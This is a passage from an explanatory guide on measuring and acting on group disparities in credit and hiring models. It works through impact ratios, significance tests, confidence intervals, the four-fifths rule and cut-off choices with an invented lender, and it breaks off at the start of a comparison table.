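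## Choosing a measure of disparity

Counting applicants and approvals by group gives the developer four numbers, here 3,000 approvals among 6,000 applicants in one group and 760 among 2,000 in the other. A measure of disparity reduces them to one number, and different measures lose different information. Some give the size of the disparity, and some give how likely a disparity that large would be by chance. Others compare only similar applicants, or compare how well the model predicts for each group. The same model can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a developer who hasn't chosen a measure in advance can nearly always find one that improved.

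### The size of the disparity

In these formulas, p is the protected group's selection rate and r is the reference group's.

| Measure | Formula | Invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | p ÷ r | 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76 |
| Selection-rate gap | r − p | 50 − 38 = 12 points |
| Denial ratio | (1 − p) ÷ (1 − r) | 0.62 ÷ 0.50 = 1.24 |
| Odds ratio | [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [r ÷ (1 − r)] | 0.61 ÷ 1.00 = 0.61 |

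The impact ratio is the usual summary measure in US hiring and lending, but it depends heavily on how selective the decision is. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.81, so only the selective employer falls below four-fifths. Yet the gap amounts to five jobs per 1,000 Black applicants at the selective employer and 170 at the other.

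When approval rates are high, the impact ratio can make a large difference in denial rates look small. A lender that approves 98% of the reference group and 90% of the protected group has an impact ratio of 0.92, which looks mild, but its denial rates are 2% and 10%, so protected-group applicants are five times as likely to be denied. Regulators have sometimes compared denial rates instead. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) cites a 2015 CFPB report in which examiners looked for disparities in denial rates.

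The odds ratio avoids the choice between comparing approvals and comparing refusals, because switching from one to the other only inverts it. For the lender with approval rates of 98% and 90%, it is 0.18, or 5.4 when inverted, and either figure indicates a large disparity. Its weakness is that people misread it as a ratio of approval rates. An odds ratio of 0.61 can mean that protected-group applicants are 76% as likely to get a loan, not 61%.

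None of these figures shows how many people benefit. Suppose a new version of the lender's model approves 60% of the reference group and 44% of the protected group. The impact ratio drops from 0.76 to 0.73, even though 120 more protected-group applicants get loans. The consultancy Charles River Associates makes the same point in *What Is disparate impact testing?* (2023), and it is a good reason to print the counts next to the ratio.

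All four measures need a yes-or-no decision, but most models produce a score first. The standardised mean difference (SMD) compares the scores directly:

SMD = (protected group's mean score − reference group's mean score) ÷ standard deviation of scores

Suppose the lender's scores follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 80 and means of 620 and 596. The SMD is −24 ÷ 80 = −0.30. A cut-off of 620 then approves 50% and 38%, as in the worked example. Lowering the cut-off to 540 would give an impact ratio of 0.90, and raising it to 700 would give 0.61, but the SMD would stay at −0.30. The SMD is therefore useful in early iterations, before anyone has chosen a cut-off. It also works for interest rates, fees and credit limits. But because it compares averages, it can miss a difference that exists only among the highest scorers, the people a selective employer hires.

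An employer that reads applications in score order should compare scores across groups even if its selection rates are equal. Raghavan and Kim point out that a developer can choose a cut-off that equalises selection rates while the ranking above it still favours one group. They also note that selection-rate measures are poorly suited to some newer hiring software, such as programs that extract skills from résumés or write descriptions of candidates, because these programs don't select anyone.

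### Chance and sample size

A gap in selection rates can arise by luck, especially in small groups. The two-proportion z-test compares the gap with the amount of random variation to expect if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection:

z = (r − p) ÷ √[q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here q is the selection rate for both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. For the lender, q is 3,760 ÷ 8,000, or 47%. The denominator is 0.0129, so z is 0.12 ÷ 0.0129, or about 9.3. If the groups had equal chances of selection, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. US legal and regulatory practice generally treats that 5% level as statistically significant, according to the documentation of SolasAI (2023), a software library for measuring disparities. A z of 9.3 is so far outside the range that it rules out chance for practical purposes.

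With 100 reference-group applicants and 50 protected-group applicants, the same rates of 50% and 38% give a z of about 1.4. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 16% of the time. If the rates and the two-to-one mix stayed the same, z would pass 1.96 at roughly 300 applicants in total. With rates of 50% and 45%, it would take about 1,730.

The z-test relies on an approximation that fails when counts are small, whereas Fisher's exact test counts every possible outcome. Suppose the lender approves 8 of 10 reference-group applicants and 3 of 10 protected-group applicants in a pilot. There are 167,960 ways to distribute 11 approvals among 20 people. In 5,860 of them, or 3.5%, the protected group gets three approvals or fewer. Results at least as lopsided in the other direction account for another 3.5%, so the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance is 7%.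 The z-test gives 2.5%, which would make the gap statistically significant.

The measures give conflicting impressions of the following results:

| Selection rates (reference, protected) | Group sizes | Impact ratio | Gap (points) | Odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 38% | 6,000 and 2,000 | 0.76 | 12 | 0.61 | 9.3 |
| 50%, 38% | 100 and 50 | 0.76 | 12 | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| 50%, 45% | 6,000 and 2,000 | 0.90 | 5 | 0.82 | 3.9 |
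| 98%, 90% | 6,000 and 2,000 | 0.92 | 8 | 0.18 | 15.8 |
| 90%, 73% | 6,000 and 2,000 | 0.81 | 17 | 0.30 | 18.8 |
| 2%, 1.5% | 6,000 and 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.4 |

A developer who checked only whether the impact ratio was below 0.80 would investigate the second and last rows, where chance is a reasonable explanation, and pass the three rows where it is not. Relying on z alone is also a problem, because z grows with the number of applicants. If groups of 600,000 and 200,000 applicants have selection rates of 50% and 49%, z is 7.7, although the impact ratio is 0.98. Raghavan and Kim note that a significant result can reflect a large sample as much as discriminatory behaviour.

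Combining a test of size with a test of significance reduces both kinds of error. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* reports simulations in which the four-fifths rule often signalled a disparity between groups that did not differ. Adding a significance test removed many of these false alarms. With the lender's samples of 100 and 50, for example, the ratio would fall below 0.80 about one time in ten even if both groups had a true selection rate of 50%.

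US employment practice has long combined selection-rate ratios with significance tests. Under the 1978 guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a ratio above four-fifths can still amount to adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, while a lower ratio may not if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. Ruland reports in *Department of Labor Relies on SIOP Members for Adverse Impact Guidance* that the Labor Department office that audited federal contractors has defined practical significance as whether a disparity reflects meaningful harm to the disfavoured group. The definition leaves the analyst to judge how much harm is meaningful.

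Courts haven't settled on a formula. In a case about promotions in Houston, the judge remarked that the usual significance threshold of two standard deviations is as arbitrary as the four-fifths threshold. According to DCI Consulting's *Adverse Impact Analyses in Bazile V. City of Houston*, the judge seemed to give more weight to a history of ratios below four-fifths than to any single test on the latest promotions. By the same reasoning, a developer of a hiring tool has better evidence of a problem from several consecutive samples with ratios near 0.75 than from one, even if none is significant alone.

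### Confidence intervals for the impact ratio

A confidence interval gives the range of impact ratios consistent with the data, so it shows the size of the disparity and its uncertainty as well as the yes or no that a significance test gives about whether the groups differ. If the lender drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

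The usual calculation works on the logarithm of the ratio. Its standard error is:

√[(1 − p) ÷ (protected-group approvals) + (1 − r) ÷ (reference-group approvals)]

For the lender this is √(0.62 ÷ 760 + 0.50 ÷ 3,000), or 0.031. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.061, and e raised to that power is 1.063. Dividing and multiplying 0.76 by 1.063 gives an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The interval excludes 1.00, so there is a real disparity, but it includes 0.80, so the lender can't be sure the model's true ratio is below four-fifths. With 100 and 50 applicants, the interval runs from 0.51 to 1.14, which is consistent with either a severe disparity or none.

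About five-sixths of the uncertainty comes from the protected group's 760 approvals. Doubling the protected group's sample would therefore narrow the interval considerably, while collecting another 6,000 reference-group applications would hardly narrow it.

Reporting the interval at every iteration keeps the team from reacting to noise. Suppose the next version of the model approves 780 protected-group applicants and the same 3,000 from the reference group. The ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.78, which would look like progress on a chart without intervals, but its interval runs from 0.73 to 0.83, nearly the same as before.

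Overlapping intervals don't prove that nothing changed, because both versions scored the same 8,000 people. The developer should instead look at the applicants whose decisions changed. If 25 protected-group applicants gained approval and five lost it, the net gain of 20 is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 20 ÷ √30, or 3.7). If 300 gained approval and 280 lost it, the same net gain could easily be due to chance (z = 20 ÷ √580, or 0.8). When decisions change in both groups, the developer can use bootstrapping, which means redrawing the 8,000 applicants at random many times, allowing repeats, and calculating the change in the ratio each time. The middle 95% of the results form an interval for the change.

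These intervals account only for chance variation in who was sampled, not for errors in assigning people to groups or differences between the test data and future applicants. In the earlier BISG example, weighting produced a ratio of 0.91 when the true ratio was 0.76, and an interval around 0.91 would have been too narrow to include 0.76.

### Controlling for legitimate factors

A raw comparison of the lender's selection rates across groups includes all applicants, whatever their finances, while a controlled comparison looks at applicants who are similar in some respect, such as how much debt they already carry.

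| | Reference group approved | Protected group approved | Impact ratio | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 2,400 of 4,000 (60%) | 448 of 800 (56%) | 0.93 | 4 |
| High debt | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 312 of 1,200 (26%) | 0.87 | 4 |
| Everyone | 3,000 of 6,000 (50%) | 760 of 2,000 (38%) | 0.76 | 12 |

Eight of the 12 points arise because a larger share of the protected group has high debts. The other four remain among people with similar debts. To get a single controlled ratio, SolasAI's software recalculates the reference group's rate as if its members were spread across the debt categories in the same proportions as the protected group. With 40% of its members in the low-debt category and 60% in the high-debt category, the reference group would have a selection rate of 42%, and the controlled ratio would be 0.38 ÷ 0.42, or 0.90. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which combines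 the evidence from all the categories, gives a z of about 3.2, so the remaining gap is probably not due to chance.

With many factors the categories become too small to count, and analysts use a regression instead. Here it would estimate:

chance of approval = 0.60 − 0.04 × (protected group) − 0.30 × (high debt)

Each term in brackets is 1 if it applies to the applicant and 0 if not. The coefficient on group membership, −0.04, is the marginal effect. Among people with the same level of debt, members of the protected group have a chance of approval four percentage points lower than others. Without the debt term, the coefficient would be −0.12, the raw gap. Many analysts prefer logistic regression, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. They then convert the result into an average change in probability so that readers can interpret it the same way.

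Caro and colleagues describe a disagreement about which factors to control for when comparing groups. Richard Pace, a consultant, argues that applicant pools differ and that using raw figures attributes the difference to the lender. The law firm Relman Colfax, which served as independent monitor of the online lender Upstart's lending model, argued that controls can hide the effect being investigated.

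Part of the case against extensive controls in testing a model is that they can hide a disparity the model produces. A model that doesn't use race gives the same score to any two people with the same inputs. If the analyst controls fully for every input, the marginal effect of race is zero, however many protected-group applicants the lender turns away. Suppose the remaining four points in the example come from differences in the length of people's credit histories. Adding that factor to the regression would remove the gap from the report, but the protected group would still get 240 fewer loans than it would at the reference group's rate.

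Full controls make more sense when the concern is that staff treated similar people differently. In the 2013 case against Ally, government analysts compared the markups that dealers had added to the interest rate set by Ally's risk model. Black borrowers paid markups 0.29 percentage points higher than those paid by white borrowers with similar base rates. The base rate already accounted for creditworthiness, so creditworthiness could not explain the difference in markups.

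Factors fall roughly into two kinds. Some describe what the person applied for, such as the product, the job or the branch. Controlling for these is usually reasonable because each represents a separate decision, as in the earlier example of car loans and credit cards, where the disparity (a ratio of 0.76) disappeared once the products were separated. Others, such as debt and credit history, are the lender's own criteria. Under the traditional framework, the lender has to justify these criteria at the second step of a case, so controlling for them at the first step assumes that it has already done so. They may also carry the effects of earlier discrimination. In model development, it is reasonable to track the raw ratio and use controlled comparisons to find out which features drive it. Controlled comparisons may matter more in employment cases if courts adopt the stricter proof of causation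 that the Office of Legal Counsel favours, since defendants would then press harder for controls.

### Whether the predictions are equally good

The most serious objection to selection rates is that they don't measure whether the decisions were right. Caro and colleagues imagine a lender that uses a highly accurate score for one group and flips coins for the other. If each group has 100 applicants, 50 of whom would repay, and the lender approves 50 from each, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. In the first group, all 50 people who would repay get loans. In the second, about 25 do, and the remaining loans go to people who will default.

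Caro and colleagues use the term "differential validity" for a difference in predictive accuracy between groups. They mostly measure it by the true-positive rate, which is the lender's approval rate among people who would repay. The false-positive rate is the approval rate among people who would default. A model satisfies equal opportunity if its true-positive rates are equal across groups, and equalized odds if its false-positive rates are equal too.

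Suppose the lender somehow knew how all 8,000 applicants would have repaid.

| | Reference group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 3,600 of 6,000 (60%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |
| True-positive rate | 2,700 of 3,600 (75%) | 684 of 1,000 (68%) |
| False-positive rate | 300 of 2,400 (12.5%) | 76 of 1,000 (7.6%) |
| Approved applicants who repay | 2,700 of 3,000 (90%) | 684 of 760 (90%) |

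Approved applicants repay equally often in both groups, but the lender rejects a larger share of the applicants who would repay in the protected group. The gap in true-positive rates is about 7 points, smaller than the 12-point gap in selection rates, because a smaller share of the protected group would repay.

These criteria conflict. If the lender matched the reference group's error rates, it would approve 750 of the protected group's good borrowers and 125 of its bad ones. That would satisfy equalized odds, but the impact ratio would be 0.875 and only 86% of approved protected-group borrowers would repay. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when groups repay at different rates, an imperfect model can't equalise the two error rates and the share of approved people who repay at the same time.

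Caro and colleagues argue that unequal validity harms people on both sides of the cut-off. Some applicants whose scores are too low are denied loans they would have repaid, and some whose scores are too high take on debts they can't handle. Nelson and another economist, Laura Blattner, found that credit scores are less accurate for minority applicants, mainly because their credit histories are shorter or thinner. Lenders have limited reason to fix this, because they lose money on a default but barely notice when they turn away a good borrower. A lender that has to show equal approval rates may also avoid a more accurate model for fear of widening the measured gap.

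They also have support in the law. ECOA's stated purpose is to make credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers". When the CFPB gave Upstart a no-action letter in 2020, it required the company to test predictive accuracy by group as well as adverse impact.

Disparate impact law starts from outcomes, as Caro and colleagues' own survey of it shows. An example in the federal housing department's 2013 rule concerned denial rates. The commentary to Regulation B described an income requirement that led a lender to reject women and minority applicants more often. The enforcement actions and private suits the paper reviews concerned approvals, interest rates and fees. Under the traditional framework, accuracy comes in later, as the lender's defence. A lender whose scores predicted equally well for everyone could still refuse one group far more often, and the first step of a case is meant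 to make the lender explain why. Caro and colleagues want regulators to weigh outcomes and accuracy together, although the CFPB's removal of the effects test in 2026 makes new federal guidance of that kind unlikely for now.

Error rates are also harder to measure than selection rates, which don't depend on repayment. The lender learns whether its 3,760 approved applicants repay, but not how many of the people it refused would have repaid (1,216 in the example). Without that number it can't calculate a true-positive rate and has to estimate it, perhaps from refused applicants' records with other lenders.

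Error rates are reliable only if the recorded outcomes are. Raghavan and Kim describe an employer that trains a model on its own past hiring decisions. If those decisions were biased, a model that copies them will appear accurate for every group, but its selection rates will show the disparity. They recommend keeping selection-rate tests and adding measures of accuracy for each group, which developers can calculate from historical data before launch.

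A third check is calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. CRA gives an example with ten score bands, in which one group defaults more often than the other in every band, for instance 20% against 15% in the top band. CRA concludes that the score understates that group's risk and so favours it, even though the group's impact ratio may be below 0.80. This conclusion holds only if the default records are themselves fair.

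The true-positive rate can also improve when a lender approves more applicants at random. Suppose the invented lender closes its selection gap by randomly approving 240 of the protected-group applicants it had refused. About 61 of them would repay and 179 would default. The impact ratio becomes 1.00, and the protected group's true-positive rate rises to 74.5%, almost the same as the reference group's 75%. But the protected group's false-positive rate rises to 25.5%, and one in four of its approved borrowers now defaults. A developer who uses error rates to check an improved impact ratio therefore needs both the true-positive and false-positive rates.

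### Matching measures to purposes

| Purpose | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure for each iteration | Impact ratio with its 95% interval | Exaggerates gaps at low selection rates and understates them at high ones |
| Showing how many people a disparity affects | Selection-rate gap and the shortfall in approvals | Depends on the number of applicants |
| Decisions that approve nearly everyone | Denial ratio or odds ratio | Readers mistake the odds ratio for a ratio of chances |
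| Checking whether chance explains a gap | z-test, or Fisher's exact test for small counts | Large samples make trivial gaps significant, and small ones hide serious gaps |
| Scores without a cut-off, prices and credit limits | Standardised mean difference | Averages can hide differences among top scorers |
| Deciding whether an iteration changed the ratio | Interval for the change, using the same applicants | Doesn't cover errors in group assignment |
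| Finding the features behind a gap, or unequal treatment by staff | Marginal effect or controlled ratio | Falls to zero once the controls include every model input |
| Checking that a smaller gap didn't come from worse predictions | True-positive and false-positive rates by group | Requires estimates for refused applicants |
| Checking that a score means the same for each group | Outcome rates by score band | Biased outcome records make a biased score look fair |

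## Setting the score cut-off and the trigger level

A developer needs two thresholds before a measurement can lead to a decision. The score cut-off determines who gets a loan or an interview. The trigger level is the size of disparity at which the developer must investigate or act, such as an impact ratio below 0.80. The developer should set them separately, because moving the cut-off can push the disparity past the trigger level even when the model hasn't changed.

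### How the cut-off changes the ratio

Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve in each group, with equal spread, and the protected group's average is half a standard deviation lower. Only the cut-off changes from row to row:

| Cut-off | Reference group selected | Protected group selected | Gap (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the reference average | 84% | 69% | 15 | 0.82 |
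| At the reference average | 50% | 31% | 19 | 0.62 |
| One standard deviation above | 16% | 7% | 9 | 0.42 |
| Two standard deviations above | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 | 0.27 |

The ratio falls as selection gets stricter because a bell curve thins out faster the further you move from its centre. With a trigger level of 0.80, this model passes only when the user selects at least 81% of the reference group. If a vendor sold it to one employer that hires nearly everyone and another that interviews one applicant in 20, only the second would see a problem, and it would be severe.

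The invented lender can use the same effect. With average scores of 620 and 596, as before, lowering the cut-off from 620 to 600 raises the ratio from 0.76 to 0.80. The lender then makes 4,552 loans instead of 3,760, and the extra 792 go to people with a higher predicted risk than anyone approved before. If the lender can afford those loans, the lower cut-off may be a good way to reduce the disparity. But a team would be wrong to log the change as a better model, because the model still ranks applicants exactly as it did.

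### Comparing candidates when the scores shift

Retraining often moves everyone's scores up or down, so a cut-off of 620 can select a different share of applicants in each iteration. Suppose a candidate model gives the lender's two groups average scores of 640 and 612, with the same spread as before.

| | Cut-off | Loans | Reference group | Protected group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
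| Baseline | 620 | 3,760 | 3,000 (50%) | 760 (38%) | 0.76 |
| Candidate, same cut-off | 620 | 4,512 | 3,592 (60%) | 920 (46%) | 0.77 |
| Candidate, same number of loans | 639 | 3,760 | 3,026 (50%) | 734 (37%) | 0.73 |

The candidate looks slightly better than the baseline at the old cut-off, but it is worse when the lender makes the same number of loans with each model.

The simplest remedy is to hold the overall selection rate fixed. For each model, the developer ranks all 8,000 applicants by score and approves the top 3,760, or 47%. This method requires no information about who repaid, and it also suits an employer with a fixed number of interview slots. But it ignores the possibility that a better model would let the lender safely approve more people.

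Holding the expected risk fixed lets a more accurate model approve more people. About 10% of the borrowers the baseline approves default. Suppose another candidate has the same gap between the groups' scores but predicts default more accurately, so the lender can approve 4,100 people before the default rate reaches 10%. It would approve 3,254 of the reference group and 846 of the protected group, and the ratio of their approval rates would be 0.78. At 3,760 loans the ratio would be 0.76, so the whole improvement comes from the extra lending that better predictions allow.

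The weak point of this method is the estimate of risk, because the lender has no repayment record for applicants whom the baseline refused but the candidate model would approve. A candidate that underestimates defaults would seem to justify a lower cut-off, which would make its selection-rate ratio look better than it should. The developer can limit this by judging both models against the same outside estimate of risk. The cut-off can also depend on whether the developer fixes the average risk of everyone approved or the risk of the person approved at the cut-off.

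A developer can also report the ratio over a range of cut-offs. Suppose a third candidate model does not change the reference group's scores but clusters the protected group's scores more tightly around a slightly higher average (602, with a standard deviation of 65). This might happen if many people in the protected group have short credit histories.

| Share of all applicants approved | Baseline ratio | Candidate ratio |
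|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 47% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The candidate model is a small improvement over the baseline at the lender's current approval rate, but it would do more harm than the baseline if the lender tightened its standards in a recession. A ratio calculated at one cut-off can't show this. The ratio should be calculated at the cut-offs the lender has used in the past and those it might plausibly adopt, leaving out approval rates it will never use because they are a distraction.

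### Testing before a cut-off exists

Early in development there may be no cut-off, and a vendor may never learn which cut-offs its clients set. The standardised mean difference does not need one because it compares groups' average scores, but it gives little information about who would be selected.

New York City faced this problem when it wrote the rules for Local Law 144, because many hiring tools only produce scores. Its first draft, in 2022, divided one group's average score by another's. For the invented lender, that would give 596 ÷ 620, or 0.96, even though the ratio of approval rates is 0.76. The result also depends on the scale, since adding 1,000 points to every score would move the ratio closer to 1 without changing anyone's rank.

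The final rules instead use a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's rate. The method depends only on the order of the scores, so auditors can apply it to any tool without asking how employers use it.

The main objection to using the median score as the cut-off is that it treats every employer as if it selected half of its applicants. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 80 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

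Coarse scores can also leave the auditor with no ratio to report. If a tool rates people from one to five stars and more than half get five, the median is five and nobody scores above it. When an auditor pools several employers' applicants, the pool's median may not be near any employer's cut-off. The law doesn't set a ratio that a tool must reach, so an employer with a poor result only has to publish it.

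A developer can improve the test with little extra work by calculating the selection-rate ratio for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of scores. Raghavan and Kim similarly recommend that firms report accuracy at the thresholds they intend to use. For tools that rank people, Raghavan and Kim suggest measures designed for search engines, which give more weight to the top of the list.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

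The lender could bring its ratio to 1.00 by keeping a cut-off of 620 for the reference group and using 596 for the protected group. Under US law this would be disparate treatment, because race would determine whether an applicant with a score of 610 got the loan. A rejected applicant would not need statistics to prove it.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban ended race-norming, in which public employment agencies reported test scores as percentiles within the applicant's own racial group.

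The EEOC's 1979 guidelines gave employers some support for other race-conscious responses to a disparity. They allowed goals and timetables based on race or sex where an employer's own analysis found actual or potential adverse impact. The Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unlawful in June 2026, and the EEOC rescinded them on 6 July, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

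There is an argument for separate cut-offs where the same score predicts different repayment rates for different groups. If protected-group applicants with a score of 600 repay as often as reference-group applicants with 620, a common cut-off of 620 rejects some protected-group applicants who are as likely to repay as reference-group applicants it accepts. It is legally safer to correct the model, for instance by adding data that better describes thin credit histories, and then apply one cut-off to everyone. On the Office of Legal Counsel's strict view, even a common cut-off carries some risk if the lender lowered it to change the racial mix of its borrowers.

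### The four-fifths rule

In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2024), Watkins and Chen trace the best-known trigger level, 80%, to guidance that California issued in 1972. They found no official explanation of the number. By one participant's account, some drafters wanted 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. The drafters would have preferred a significance test but thought it impractical for the state's enforcement staff.

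A federal contracting office adopted the four-fifths figure in a 1974 memo, and four agencies wrote it into the Uniform Guidelines in 1978. At the time, the EEOC had as many as 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to decide which to pursue first.

Under the guidelines, federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a higher rate that way. Besides the exceptions for small samples and significant differences, the guidelines recognise that recruitment can distort the figure. Special efforts to attract minority applicants may lower their selection rate by enlarging the pool, while discouraging them from applying may raise it. Official answers published with the guidelines said the rule was "not intended as a legal definition".

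Employers that fell below 0.80 had to validate the test, which means showing that it measures something the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential documentation requirements for one kind of validity study and 19 for another. Employers could avoid this work by staying above 0.80, so a rule for sorting cases became a target long before anyone built it into software.

Courts never adopted the four-fifths rule as their test. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that it had been no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts", and several appeals courts have made similar statements. Raghavan and Kim cite cases in which plaintiffs with a ratio below four-fifths lost because the samples were small, and others in which a ratio above four-fifths did not protect the employer.

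The rule is losing its official status. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts, which contain the four-fifths rule, in November 2026 with effect from January 2027, but it has not yet issued the final rule. The EEOC's summary says that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. National Law Review notes that employers would still be liable under Title VII but would lose the accepted method of defending a test.

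### Other trigger levels

Some lenders and consultants use a trigger of 0.90, the figure one side wanted in California in 1972. Others use a gap of more than two standard deviations, which is roughly where a z-test becomes significant at the 5% level. Courts have relied on that threshold since *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Supreme Court case about the selection of Mexican Americans for Texas grand juries. Many developers act only when a disparity is both large and unlikely to be due to chance.

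These rules give different results often enough to matter. In the first three rows below, the lender approves 3,000 of 6,000 reference-group applicants. The last row is a small pilot.

| Protected group approved | Ratio and z | Below 0.80 | Below 0.90 | z above 2 | Below 0.80 and z above 2 | Below 0.90 and z above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 of 2,000 | 0.76, 9.3 | Act | Act | Act | Act | Act |
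| 840 of 2,000 | 0.84, 6.2 | Pass | Act | Act | Pass | Act |
| 920 of 2,000 | 0.92, 3.1 | Pass | Pass | Act | Pass | Pass |
| 19 of 50 (reference group 50 of 100) | 0.76, 1.4 | Act | Act | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The pilot passes the combined rules only because it has too few people. A developer who uses a combined rule should add a third outcome, "collect more data", for samples too small to be conclusive.

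Lenders have had to choose their own thresholds. Watkins and Chen note that neither Regulation B nor Regulation C, which governs mortgage reporting, mentions the four-fifths rule. A lawyer complained to Black and colleagues that regulators had provided "no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance", and the researchers found that firms differed in the level of disparity that prompted further analysis.

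One institution in the study compared the default rates its model predicted for each group with the group's historical rates, instead of using a ratio of selection rates. It considered the fair lending risk low if the model didn't widen the historical difference between groups. A model could pass this check while refusing one group far more often, and if the past records reflect earlier discrimination, the benchmark does too.

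### When the trigger level becomes the target

In a lawsuit, a selection-rate test uses past decisions about real applicants to determine whether an employer should have to justify a practice. Raghavan and Kim argue that the test serves a different purpose once developers build models to pass it.

Developers can fit a model to the 0.80 threshold in two ways. Some algorithms search for the most accurate model whose selection-rate ratio is at least 0.80. More commonly, according to Raghavan and Kim, a firm tests a finished model, removes the data that contribute most to the disparity, rebuilds the model and repeats the process until it passes. In both cases, a plaintiff may be unable to get past the first step of a case, so nobody asks whether the model predicts job performance, even though the threshold was meant to prompt such questions.

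A fixed target also gives developers no incentive to go beyond it. The invented lender needs 40 more protected-group approvals to reach a ratio of 0.80 and 240 to reach parity. An algorithm set only to reach 0.80 can stop without finding the other 200, even if adding them would barely reduce accuracy. A measured 0.80 also doesn't guarantee 0.80 in use, since with the lender's sample sizes the 95% interval runs from 0.75 to 0.85.

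Automatic enforcement also removes some of the judgement from the work. Psychologists who design employment tests have long weighed selection rates against validity and the demands of the job. With an automated constraint, the developer sets the trade-off in advance and may never see the alternatives the algorithm rejected. For example, a developer may prefer not to rely heavily on where applicants went to college but get a model that does, because nobody wrote that preference into the objective.

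Firms may also be tempted to meet the target by changing the test instead of the model. If the lender adds 200 well-qualified protected-group applicants to its test data and the model approves them all, the measured rate rises to 960 of 2,200, or 44%, and the ratio to 0.87, but actual applicants fare no better. A firm that relies on a significance test can get a similar result by testing fewer people. Raghavan and Kim add that an honest developer may still be wrong, because a model that passes with applicants in New York may fail with applicants in Atlanta. They also oppose giving firms legal immunity for passing an audit.

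Computer scientists have turned the four-fifths rule into a formula called "disparate impact", and Watkins and Chen object to the name as much as the use. Under the formula, a data set has disparate impact if the minority's selection rate is at most 0.8 times the majority's. The formula drops the rule's exceptions for small samples and significant differences. It also compares the minority with the majority instead of with the group that has the highest rate, so it would miss a disparity against the majority.

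More importantly, the ratio covers only part of the legal analysis. The parties may dispute, for instance, whether to compare the women hired as firefighters in Brooklyn with the women of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and plaintiffs have lost cases by choosing too broad a population. A court also considers causation, the employer's justification and possible alternatives. A developer who writes "no disparate impact" beside a ratio of 0.83 is therefore making a legal claim that the ratio can't support.

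### The case for a simple number

A trigger level is still useful to a developer. The agencies adopted the four-fifths threshold because they had more cases than staff, and a team that builds hundreds of candidate models can't investigate each one closely either. Anyone can calculate the ratio from four counts, without outcome records. Despite their criticism, Raghavan and Kim think selection-rate tests can push firms to look for equally accurate models with smaller disparities.

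Choosing the trigger level in advance also makes it harder to argue for exceptions. If a lender has no trigger level and a promising model has a ratio of 0.78, somebody will argue that 0.78 is fine. Clear expectations change what firms do, as the spread of BISG showed, but firms may also do no more than is expected, as with the lenders that tested only for race and sex.

A trigger level does least harm when it is used to start investigations and not to clear models. The hypothetical lender might decide, before its first iteration, to compare every model at 3,760 approvals, to investigate any ratio below 0.90 with a z above 2, and to record the ratios at approval rates of 20% and 80% whatever the result. Its baseline, with a ratio of 0.76, would prompt an investigation, and so would a candidate at 0.84, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

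## Comparing candidate models at each iteration

A test population, a measure and a trigger level are enough for a developer to judge one model. Choosing between models also requires a performance tolerance, which is how much predictive performance the developer will give up for a smaller disparity. If the tolerance is too strict, the search may change nothing, and if it is too loose, the lender may make many more bad loans.

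### The loop

1. Choose the baseline model, the test population, the disparity measure, the cut-off rule, the trigger level and the performance tolerance, and write them down.
2. Measure the baseline's accuracy and its impact ratio for every group.
3. Build candidates by changing the baseline's features, settings, target or training method.
4. Score every candidate on the same people with the same cut-off rule.
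5. Discard any candidate that falls outside the tolerance or creates a new disparity for another group.
6. Compare the rest, and check whether the best candidate's improvement could be due to chance.
7. Record the choice, the reason for it and the figures for the candidates that lost. Start the next iteration from the winner.

The tolerance should always be measured from the original baseline. If each round's winner became the new baseline, a 1% tolerance could add up to a loss of nearly 10% over ten rounds.

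The hypothetical lender measures performance by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The lender calculates AUC on past loans, where it knows who repaid, and selection rates on its 8,000 applicants. It accepts a drop of up to 1% from the baseline's AUC of 0.780, so a candidate model needs an AUC of at least 0.772. It approves the 3,760 highest-scoring applicants under every model and investigates any impact ratio below 0.90.

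| Model | Change from the baseline | AUC | Protected group approved (of 2,000) | Impact ratio | Ratio, women to men |
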